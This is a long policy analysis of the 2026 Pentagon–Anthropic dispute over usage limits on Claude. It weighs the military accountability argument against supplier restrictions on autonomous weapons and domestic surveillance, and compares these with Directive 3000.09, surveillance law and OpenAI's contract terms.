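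Combined with what officials have said, the argument has four steps:

1. Elected officials, and the commanders under them, answer to the public for the use of force. A company's executives do not.
2. A limit that a supplier writes today may bind in an emergency that nobody foresaw.
3. Commanders cannot plan around a tool if its supplier disputes what they may use it for.
4. The military should therefore not rely on a supplier that keeps such limits.

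The argument applies even if the supplier means well, because its executives are unelected. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions".

### Who answers for the use of force

Anthropic accepts that military decisions belong to the government. The disagreement is over whether a company makes such a decision when it declines to supply a product for a particular purpose. If Anthropic will not sell Claude for autonomous weapons, the President can still order the military to build them with something else, although the refusal makes his policy slower or more expensive to carry out.

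Thayer, the institute's senior fellow, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In his version, the accountability argument depends on how quickly the military can replace the product. A company that refuses to sell something the military can easily buy elsewhere is making an ordinary commercial choice, but it can decide whether an operation goes ahead if it refuses to support a product the military already depends on.

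That dependence was real in early 2026. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported that Under Secretary Michael said defence leaders had realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. But Hegseth told the company on 24 February that he had many other vendors. Both men could be right, because other models existed but the department took about seven months to move its work to them. The argument is strongest for that transition.

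The argument for government control would also be stronger if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, because a handful of companies would then have set national policy on a kind of weapon without anyone voting on it. This did not happen in 2026, when the department signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

O'Neill goes further than Thayer. If a company may not decide when the country uses its technology, it seems to have a duty to supply it. The Defense Production Act creates a duty of this kind by letting the President require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, though it is unclear whether the Act could force a company to change its terms of use. But a duty to supply is a reason against exclusion, which deprives the military of the product. Officials should bargain for Claude or try to compel its supply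 if they think the military needs it, and buy from a competitor if they think the military can manage without it.

In November, the institute urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. According to Foretek (2026), it pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of the most advanced models. This is a fair point, since the public has a greater interest in controlling a technology if it is as dangerous as its makers say. But Congress can exercise that control through legislation, whereas the demand that Anthropic refused came from a departmental memorandum.

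### "Any lawful use" as a rule for every supplier

The "any lawful use" term makes the first premise a condition of purchase. The January memorandum called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to the court's April order, as excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy. Michael said that a company cannot sell AI to the department and not "let it do Department of War things", as quoted by Fortune (2026).

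There is a good case for limiting military use through law rather than suppliers' usage policies. Legislators can change the law, while a usage policy changes when a company's management does. The law also applies to every supplier, so officials don't have to negotiate a separate code of conduct with each one. An analyst working in Maven may not know which company's model produced a report, and it would be awkward if her permissions depended on the supplier.

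Under an "all lawful uses" term, the department's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful, often on classified matters. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has little chance to disagree. The law also leaves gaps on both restricted uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentions an email in which Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The term therefore still depends on trust, but in the department rather than the supplier. That is defensible because courts, inspectors general and Congress oversee the department, while nobody comparable oversees Anthropic's usage policy. Even so, it is understandable that a supplier would want something in writing.

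The department may also have applied the rule unevenly. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. The department conceded nothing if those clauses only restate existing law, but if they go further, it accepted from OpenAI much of what it refused from another supplier. OpenAI has publicly quoted only some of the contract language, so settling this would require the full contracts.

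### Emergencies that no contract foresees

Michael usually argues the second premise through examples. He described to the technology publication Pirate Wires a scenario in which hundreds of drones descend on American troops. People couldn't fight off that many, but an AI-assisted laser could destroy them. Anthropic's negotiators agreed to an exception for that case. He then tried to think of every other wartime situation that might need an exception. On a podcast covered by SecurityWeek, he said the military needs AI for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

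Economists would call this a problem of incomplete contracts. No agreement can list every future situation, so it matters who decides unforeseen cases. The department decides them under "any lawful use", whereas Anthropic's policy leaves them to the supplier, at least when they fall within a restricted category. The exception for drone swarms supports Michael's argument, because it suggests that the original wording covered a use that Anthropic, once asked, did not want to forbid.

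But the problem is smaller than his examples suggest. Anthropic's final position restricted only two categories of use, so it allowed unforeseen uses outside them. Anthropic also cannot enforce its policy on military systems, so a contract term would not stop an officer from using the model against an incoming missile, and any legal dispute could be settled afterwards. When the government breaks a contract, the courts generally award the company money. A refusal trained into the model would be more serious, because the officer could not ignore it, but the department tests each version before deployment and can include missile defence in those tests.

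The missile example is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for the weapons limit, which is that Claude cannot yet do such work reliably. If the company is right, Claude could fail during a 90-second emergency, when there would be little time to correct the error. Existing defences such as the Patriot system can already fire automatically without a language model.

A better example for the department comes from Ukraine. In September 2023, Elon Musk wrote that he had refused an emergency request to extend Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX, to Sevastopol in Crimea, because the aim was to attack the Russian fleet there. One executive could decide whether an ally carried out an operation because SpaceX runs the network and controls its coverage from day to day. Anthropic, by contrast, delivers a finished copy of Claude that it cannot see or switch off once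 the department has installed it. The Starlink case is therefore a strong reason to worry about suppliers that operate a live service, but a weaker reason to worry about Claude on military systems.

### The meeting of 4 December

The department also points to a conversation in which, it says, Anthropic claimed a veto. Albergotti (2026) first reported the conversation on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. He wrote that Michael had asked Amodei in early December what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them, and that Amodei's answer had outraged Michael.

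Three days later The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a defence official's version, in which the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile in a nuclear attack and the meeting took place in January. The official described Amodei's answer as an invitation to call the company. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's team said a missile barrage might qualify as an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". In a sworn declaration of 24 March, he dated the conversation to 4 December and said the department would have had to call Anthropic "in real time" for permission to cross one of its red lines.

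Anthropic disputes this. A spokesperson told NBC News that every version of the company's proposed contract language would have let its models "support missile defense and similar uses" (*Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*). A person familiar with the talks told NBC that the changes Anthropic proposed in December allowed wide use for missile defence and cyber operations.

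The accounts from the Pentagon's side agree about the telephone call but differ on the date and the weapon, perhaps only because the subject came up more than once. Anthropic's answer is about the drafts, not what anyone said, so both sides could be telling the truth. Someone at Anthropic may have suggested a call while its lawyers were writing a general permission for missile defence. If so, the drafts matter more, because they contain the terms the department would have had to follow.

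The court record gives little support to the department's claim, made in Michael's memorandum of 2 March, that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The record includes three months of emails and draft terms, but Judge Lin found no evidence in it that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. In a later declaration, Michael said the phrase referred to the offer of exceptions, so on his own account Anthropic was offering to relax a limit.

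He still has a practical point. Under a flat prohibition, a commander knows he must use something else and can plan accordingly. If an exception depends on a phone call, he may be tempted to build Claude into a defence and then have to wait for someone at Anthropic to answer. If Anthropic did propose this, it was a bad term, and the department was right to reject it. But rejecting a term is part of negotiating a contract, and the parties kept exchanging drafts until March.

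### Planning around a disputed tool

The third premise mattered most in the D.C. Circuit. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). "Unexpectedly" is important because a commander can plan around a known limit, such as a missile's range, but has much more trouble if he believes he has permission and the supplier later disagrees. According to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear losing functions that it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". That fear extends beyond the two restricted uses to work that the department believes Anthropic has already allowed.

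The main evidence for such a disagreement is the second disputed episode, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Michael's memorandum says that the question came "during a time of active military operations" and that Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted the use. RedState reports that press articles Anthropic placed in the record identify the operation as the capture of Maduro, and that defence officials afterwards wondered whether they could depend on Claude.

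Anthropic gives a different account. Amodei said publicly on 26 February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations" and had never tried to limit its technology case by case. He had given the department the same assurance about this use.

The record does not show what the executive asked. The executive may have wanted to know whether Claude could do the job, whether the contract or the law allowed it, or whether it was right. A supplier ought to ask the first question, and the second is part of managing any contract. Only the third resembles a veto, and even if the executive asked it, Michael identifies nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use. His account also reached the court third-hand, having passed from the executive to the vendor to the department.

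The department has to plan for future operations, and an official who hears that a supplier is asking questions about a raid may reasonably wonder what it will do after the next one. The official can ask the company, and Amodei gave the answer the department wanted. The episode justifies demanding clearer terms and a named contact for such questions, but it is weak evidence that Claude would have failed anyone during an operation.

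The two sides still describe the same policy differently. In November Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "weapons development", but the conservative outlet RedState, in its long report on the majority's reasoning, lists weapons development among the uses the company has permitted. Either the terms are unclear, which strengthens the third premise, or a senior official has misdescribed them. Some people with military experience do not share the department's view. According to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

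### The limits that other suppliers set

If officials literally applied the conclusion that the military should not rely on a supplier that keeps limits on how its product is used, they would disqualify many existing contractors. Commercial software licences usually restrict how many people may use a program and on which machines. The Navy, for example, copied three-dimensional graphics software from a German company, Bitmanagement, onto hundreds of thousands of computers. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the Navy had broken a condition of its licence by failing to track use of the program. Bitmanagement eventually received $154,400 in damages, and nobody called the company a security risk.

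Manufacturers also restrict repairs by withholding technical data and software tools, which can leave soldiers unable to fix their own equipment. This affects wartime readiness more directly than most licence terms do. Hegseth responded by bargaining, telling the Army in April 2025 to seek a right to repair in its contracts. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, draws a similar contrast within AI purchasing. It argues that the department had published a coherent strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems, and then pursued Anthropic with "threats and punitive measures".

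Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons more closely resembles a warranty or a safety rating. A manufacturer may refuse to honor the warranty on a product that the customer has modified or used for the wrong job, and an aircraft maker specifies the loads and speeds its airframe can take. Anthropic likewise says its model is not ready for use in autonomous weapons. But the armed services issue their own airworthiness approvals, and a commander can accept the risk of exceeding a limit, whereas Anthropic wanted to make that decision itself. The comparison therefore supports its right to warn against the use more clearly than its right to forbid it.

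The surveillance limit fits the comparison less well. Amodei did give a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But his main concern was that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgement about what the government should do, and an aircraft maker does not normally tell the Air Force which targets to bomb. The department's claim that such a limit is unusual among defence suppliers is therefore stronger here.

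Even if a condition of sale is unusual, the buyer can turn it down. A legal brief published by the Society for the Rule of Law, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers, argues that a private company may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, and that the department may refuse them. The department had known about both limits from the start, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another vendor.

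A more careful version of the argument would address dependence on any single supplier rather than one supplier's attitude. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state loses control over its decisions when a model it cannot easily replace is central to a military system. Even without bad intent, the supplier can build restrictions into the model, change its behaviour in a new version, or withdraw or reprice the service. They propose asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Their paper is conceptual and has no empirical tests, but the question is useful. A company that accepts "any lawful use" can also go bankrupt, raise its prices or release a bad update, so a military that depended on it alone would have the same problem.

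### How far the argument reaches

The three premises give officials a good reason to choose another supplier, which is the mildest of the five degrees of exclusion. A buyer who needs a tool for every lawful purpose should not pay for one that has exceptions, and Anthropic does not argue otherwise. The premises can also justify ending a contract if the work comes close to a restricted use or the parties cannot agree on what the terms allow. They are much less relevant to a contract for summarising documents or checking code, where neither limit is likely to come up.

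Barring Anthropic from sensitive systems is harder to judge. The department told the California court that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, because its model might reach a weapons system inside another company's product. This is the department's best argument for going beyond a refusal to buy, although it does not appear in Michael's memorandum. The department could meet the concern by requiring prime contractors to secure "any lawful use" rights for AI components in the systems that need them. This rule would apply to every supplier, and Anthropic could satisfy it by agreeing to the term. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that filed a brief for Anthropic, argues that the 2018 Act itself puts mitigation ahead of outright bans. To justify barring Anthropic by name, an official would also need to argue on security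 grounds that the company would break or secretly undermine the terms it signs.

The argument does not support a ban across all federal agencies, because it concerns the use of force, and an agency that supervises housing finance conducts no military operations. Some civilian agencies carry out surveillance or investigations and could ask for their own terms, but most of the agencies that dropped Claude in February had no such work at stake.

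This argument supports a ban on contractors' private dealings even less. A defence company that uses Claude in its civilian business gives Anthropic no say over any military operation. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the department's Section 4713 designation, which the institute's brief defended, did not restrict that business. Officials might want the wider ban to put pressure on Anthropic or warn other developers. Accountability for the use of force cannot justify that, because officials would be using their control over military purchases to govern private trade that Congress never put under their authority.

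## Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance: what supplier limits add to the law

A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" relies on the law alone to prevent the two restricted uses. The value of a supplier's own limits therefore depends on what the law already forbids. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, but the law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians whatever weapon they use, and a Pentagon policy adds rules on design and testing. The Constitution and several statutes govern surveillance of Americans, but Congress wrote most of those statutes before companies began selling records of where people go and what they read online.

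### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, classifies weapons by what the human operator does. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An operator-supervised weapon also selects its own targets, but a person watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, as many guided missiles do.

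The Directive bans none of these. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On this reading, the rule doesn't require a person to approve each shot, although readers often assume it does. A commander could satisfy it by deciding to release an autonomous drone over a particular area for an hour, without anyone approving its individual targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) valued the reference to human judgment but criticised the department for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012.

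The testing rules are firmer. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the military fields them. A substantial change to the algorithms requires a new review, which would matter a great deal for language models because developers replace them every few months.

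Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles or drones. Defence against a drone swarm, the example Under Secretary Michael used to argue against Anthropic's limit, would probably fall under the second exemption. The department therefore already had a written distinction between that kind of defence and other autonomous weapons, which the negotiators could have copied into the contract.

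The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Breaking Defense reported that in 2019 a spokesperson said the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a qualifying weapon or officials had granted waivers, so outsiders have little evidence of how strict the reviewers would be. The Directive does not cover cyber weapons, and according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

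### The revision ordered in June 2026

A deputy secretary signed the 2023 text, and a successor can replace it. In June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days to update the Directive. The memorandum also calls for an annual review from then on to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. The deadline for the update fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department had not published a new version by late September, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, which cited the *Washington Post*.

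Other decisions also suggest that the department wants more autonomy. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished document, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future, so the statements can both be true. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

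American diplomats have meanwhile been resisting similar rules abroad. Anonymous sources told the *Washington Post* that at talks in Geneva in September, American and Russian officials removed several requirements from a draft United Nations text on lethal autonomous weapons. One would have required a person to review targets chosen by AI before an attack, and another would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably. The newspaper noted that the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 Directive. The State Department did not respond to the *Post*'s questions.

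None of this proves that the revised Directive will be weaker. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the present definitions rather than replacing them, while officials and critics still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. But a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" accepts whatever rules the department writes next. If officials drop a requirement, the range of lawful uses grows without anyone having to renegotiate the contract.

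### Are today's models too unreliable for autonomous weapons?

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons mainly by arguing that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He defined these weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and he supported the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the AI systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

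Amodei gave no test results, so outsiders must take the claim partly on trust, but it is plausible. Language models can state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, and an enemy has good reason to feed them misleading inputs. A weapon may also need a lower error rate than an assistant. If a model misjudges one image in a hundred, an analyst who checks its work may still find it useful, but a network of weapons that acted on a thousand such judgements a day would attack about ten wrong targets. The judges who ruled against Anthropic in Washington also stressed how unpredictable these models are, which hurt the company's case but supports Amodei's claim.

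The department can answer that it has to test its weapons anyway. If Amodei is right, a weapon that relied on Claude would fail the trials in the Directive and never reach the field, so the supplier's limit would make no difference. The limit would matter if Claude passed. Anthropic would then be blocking a weapon the department had shown to work, and could no longer defend the limit on grounds of reliability. The limit would also matter if officials waived the review or tested carelessly, because it would then stop a dangerous weapon that the department's procedure had let through.

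The value of the limit therefore depends largely on how well one expects the Pentagon to test weapons in wartime, when officials have both the power and a reason to skip steps. Little is public about the senior review, which gives some grounds for doubt. But a limit based on unreliability should come with a condition for ending it, and Amodei did not name a test or an error rate that would satisfy him, so the department could not know when the restriction would lapse.

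### What surveillance law forbids and what it permits

The department cannot lawfully read Americans' email or tap their telephones at will. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied it to seven days of a phone company's records of a customer's phone location. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena for many records held by phone and internet companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 regulates wiretaps and similar collection for intelligence purposes, and the Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps the military out of civilian law enforcement.

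The law leaves a gap when the government buys data, as two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), explained in a brief for Anthropic filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Data brokers collect and sell records from phone apps, websites, credit bureaus and public registers. The 1986 Act restricts what the government may demand from communications companies, but it does not mention brokers. The department maintains that the 1978 Act does not cover purchases either, and that *Carpenter* does not require it to get a court order for data that anyone can buy. Its manual lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe that a departmental function requires it, and information for sale counts as publicly available.

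The department has used this freedom. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and that its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which gave Anthropic its facility clearance, and other parts of the department bought access to records that can reveal which websites people visit. The company X-Mode sold military customers the locations of people who used a weather app, Muslim prayer apps and dating apps.

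Even where a statute applies, officials may read it broadly and in secret. The ACLU and CDT recall that after 2001 the government collected records of nearly every phone call in the country under a power to obtain records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Its lawyers reasoned that a small fraction of the call records might prove useful later. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents. People who suspect that an agency is watching them also struggle to sue, because they usually cannot prove the surveillance.

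The two groups are advocates and chose the worst examples, but many of their facts come from the agencies' own letters and memoranda. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has also acknowledged that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives".

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use AI for it. This can be reconciled with the record of commercial data purchases, because an official who regards such data as public may not think of analysing it as surveillance. In that case, a promise not to conduct illegal surveillance would not restrict the analysis.

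### From a phone's trail to a named person

The ACLU and CDT say that location files often come without names, and that AI can add the names faster than any human. In a hypothetical case, an agency buys 60 days of location records for 100,000 phones in one city, with a random number in place of each owner's name.

1. One phone spends its nights at a particular house and most working days at a hospital. Property records list two owners of the house, and the hospital's website names one of them as a nurse. The agency now knows whose phone it is.
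2. The same trail shows her at a mosque on Fridays, at a union office on two evenings and once at a cancer clinic.
3. Purchased browsing records connect her household to pages about chemotherapy and to an online forum for opponents of a war.
4. Someone on that forum, writing under a false name, complains about a cancelled night shift and a power cut. Both dates fit the nurse's movements, so the agency can guess that she wrote the posts.

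The agency now knows her religion, union activity, probable illness and political opinions. In the department's view, the agency didn't legally need a warrant for any of the four steps. Under *Carpenter*, it would have needed one to demand a week's records of the same movements from her phone company for a criminal investigation.

An analyst could have done this twenty years ago with paper records, but it would have taken far longer. If one person takes an analyst four hours, a file of 100,000 people takes 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work. If a language model needs one minute per person, a hundred copies running together would finish in about 17 hours. The shortage of analysts used to protect most people from this kind of attention, so legislators never had to write that protection into law.

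Speed also increases the number of mistakes. Even if the model named the right owner 95% of the time, 5,000 people in the file would have someone else's data linked to their name. The ACLU and CDT cite at least 12 wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on mistaken face recognition, which is a much simpler kind of matching.

American law mostly controls how an agency obtains each record. It places far fewer limits on what the agency may infer by combining records. Amodei described this problem when he wrote that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of any person's life. His account of the law is accurate on this point, and "any lawful use" would permit much of what he feared.

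### Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the same day as the orders against Anthropic, and published parts of it the next day. It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The published contract language is narrower than the three "red lines" OpenAI claims to uphold.

Under the weapons clause, the department will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, not human control of every attack. If the department approves an autonomous weapon under the Directive, it could argue that the clause does not apply because no policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit would still rule out that weapon.

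OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so relaxing them later would not loosen its terms. The published text supports this only in part. The sentence on testing cites the Directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control has no date. After the revision that Trump ordered, the department could claim that the newer policy decides where human control is necessary. Other parts of the contract may settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

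The first surveillance clause was weaker still. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with existing legal authorities. An agency with any internal rules could say its monitoring was constrained, and purchased data might not count as private. After public criticism, OpenAI negotiated new language within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*.

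The amended clause forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, expressly including tracking or monitoring them with commercially acquired personal data. It is stronger than Anthropic's public wording in two respects. It names purchased data, and it does not require the surveillance to be "mass", so it should protect a single journalist as well as a whole city. Anthropic has not publicly defined how many people must be surveilled for the surveillance to count as "mass".

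The clause's weak words are "intentionally" and "deliberate". The ACLU and CDT describe agencies buying global datasets to look for foreigners, expecting the data to include Americans, and treating those Americans' records as collected unintentionally. An agency that ran the worked example on such a dataset might say it was looking for foreign agents. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the promise to what the law already prohibits. The sentence about commercial data makes that reading harder to defend, because that sentence would have little purpose if the clause only repeated the law.

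| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI, as first signed | OpenAI, as amended on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No change announced |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, even of individuals |
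| Purchased data | Amodei's main example, though the limit does not name it | Not named | Named |
| The department's intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | Not named | Need a new agreement |
| What the supplier can observe | Nothing on military systems | Use of its cloud service | No change announced |

The exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could matter more than the wording, because these agencies hold much of the relevant data. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" this exclusion, but it does not appear in the language the company quoted. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week raised further questions about how far it would go for the government.

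### Who could check compliance

Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude on military systems, so its limits depended on the department's good faith and on the refusals the model had learned in training. OpenAI kept more control. It provides its models to the department only as a cloud service and runs its own safety software, including classifiers, programs that flag prohibited requests. Some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances and work with the government. The company says these arrangements let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

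OpenAI also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its contract does not allow. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a weapon with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre, so restricting the model to the cloud makes fully autonomous use harder but does not rule it out.

Even a supplier that sees every request would have difficulty detecting surveillance. A classifier may detect that an analyst is matching phones to addresses, but it probably cannot determine whether the phones' owners are Americans, who supplied the file, or whether a court approved the search. A cleared engineer could ask but could not make the answers public. The department excluded Anthropic and signed with OpenAI, although OpenAI kept more control over its model in use. OpenAI operates the service from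 day to day, so it could interrupt an operation in a way that Anthropic could not.

Inspectors general and congressional committees can look at classified uses directly. Neither company's published terms give them or any other independent body a role in checking compliance with these limits.

### The public interest in private limits

The best argument for supplier limits is that a developer can refuse a use before the law settles whether to allow it. Congress may need years to decide whether agencies should use AI to combine purchased records, and the courts may never hear a case in which someone can prove that an agency did so. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that legislators and generals do not. Finally, the surveillance limit protects people who take no part in the negotiations, since the department and its supplier might both profit from a contract that harms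 those people.

Supplier limits also draw public attention to questions that had been hidden. Few people outside the government had reason to read Directive 3000.09 before Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's amendment is the clearest evidence that these limits have a practical effect. Within days, public criticism led the company to make a written commitment on commercial data that Congress had not managed to impose.

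The same episode shows how easily private rules can change. OpenAI rewrote its terms over a weekend, and Anthropic had given up all but two of its restrictions during the autumn talks. In a statement after the orders, Anthropic responded to the complaint about democratic control by describing its limits as "high-level usage areas" rather than operational decisions. That distinction addresses who commands the military, but it does not make the company's choice of areas more representative of the public.

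Government departments' internal rules can change quietly too. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy to let its chief AI officer waive requirements, including the department's list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Citizens who want durable protection therefore have little reason to prefer an agency's internal policy to a company's. Statutes are better than both because officials cannot waive them unless Congress allows it.

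A supplier's limit also covers only its own product. The department moved its classified work to other companies, so Anthropic's refusal no longer prevents anything there. A company may still reasonably decline to take part in something that others will do anyway, but the refusal then mainly protects its own conduct and reputation.

### Minab and the uses that the limits leave out

Anthropic's limits permitted a wide range of military work. The *Washington Post* reported that US forces used Claude to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. As long as people approve the strikes, this use does not make Claude a fully autonomous weapon, and Claude may not even count as a weapon system under the Directive.

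During that war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and killed an estimated 120 children. Amnesty International put the total death toll at 156 and called it an unlawful American strike. The Pentagon opened an investigation. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have breached the company's red lines.

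His answer was probably correct as a reading of the terms. Nobody has publicly established that Claude had any part in the strike, and a wrong target can come from old maps or human error. But the answer shows two weaknesses in supplier limits. The supplier could not find out what its own model had done, even after a disaster. And the rule it had fought for depends on whether a person approves the attack, but doesn't require that person to have the time or information to notice a mistake. If an officer must approve hundreds of AI-suggested targets in a day, the approval may add little protection.

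The surveillance limit also has gaps. It does not protect foreigners. The ACLU and CDT, which support Anthropic, cite press reports that the company did not object to the use of Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. That material can include Americans' messages to people abroad. The groups concede that this raises questions about what Anthropic means by mass domestic surveillance.

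Broader limits would protect more people, but they would also strengthen the department's complaint about a private veto. A developer that wanted to approve target lists would have to take part in individual operations, which Anthropic says is not its role. Anthropic's two limits were narrow, which made them easier to defend as conditions of sale but also meant they could do little about what happened at Minab.

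### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has so far asked for information about autonomous weapons instead of restricting them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 required the Secretary to report and explain any changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the 2026 act, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. These laws make it harder for the department to relax the rules without Congress knowing, but they do not prevent it from relaxing them, and the public may not see the reports.

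Trump's order to revise the Directive prompted questions from individual members of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego asked in a letter whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from AI. That question bears more directly on the Minab problem than either company's contract does.

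The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's version with detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June, which would require the Pentagon to update its own policy, taking many of the same issues into account. In July the association thought it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass the full Congress. The difference matters to suppliers because a statutory rule would bind the department whichever company's model it used, while the House version would largely let the officials who want to use the weapons decide what counts as "lawful".

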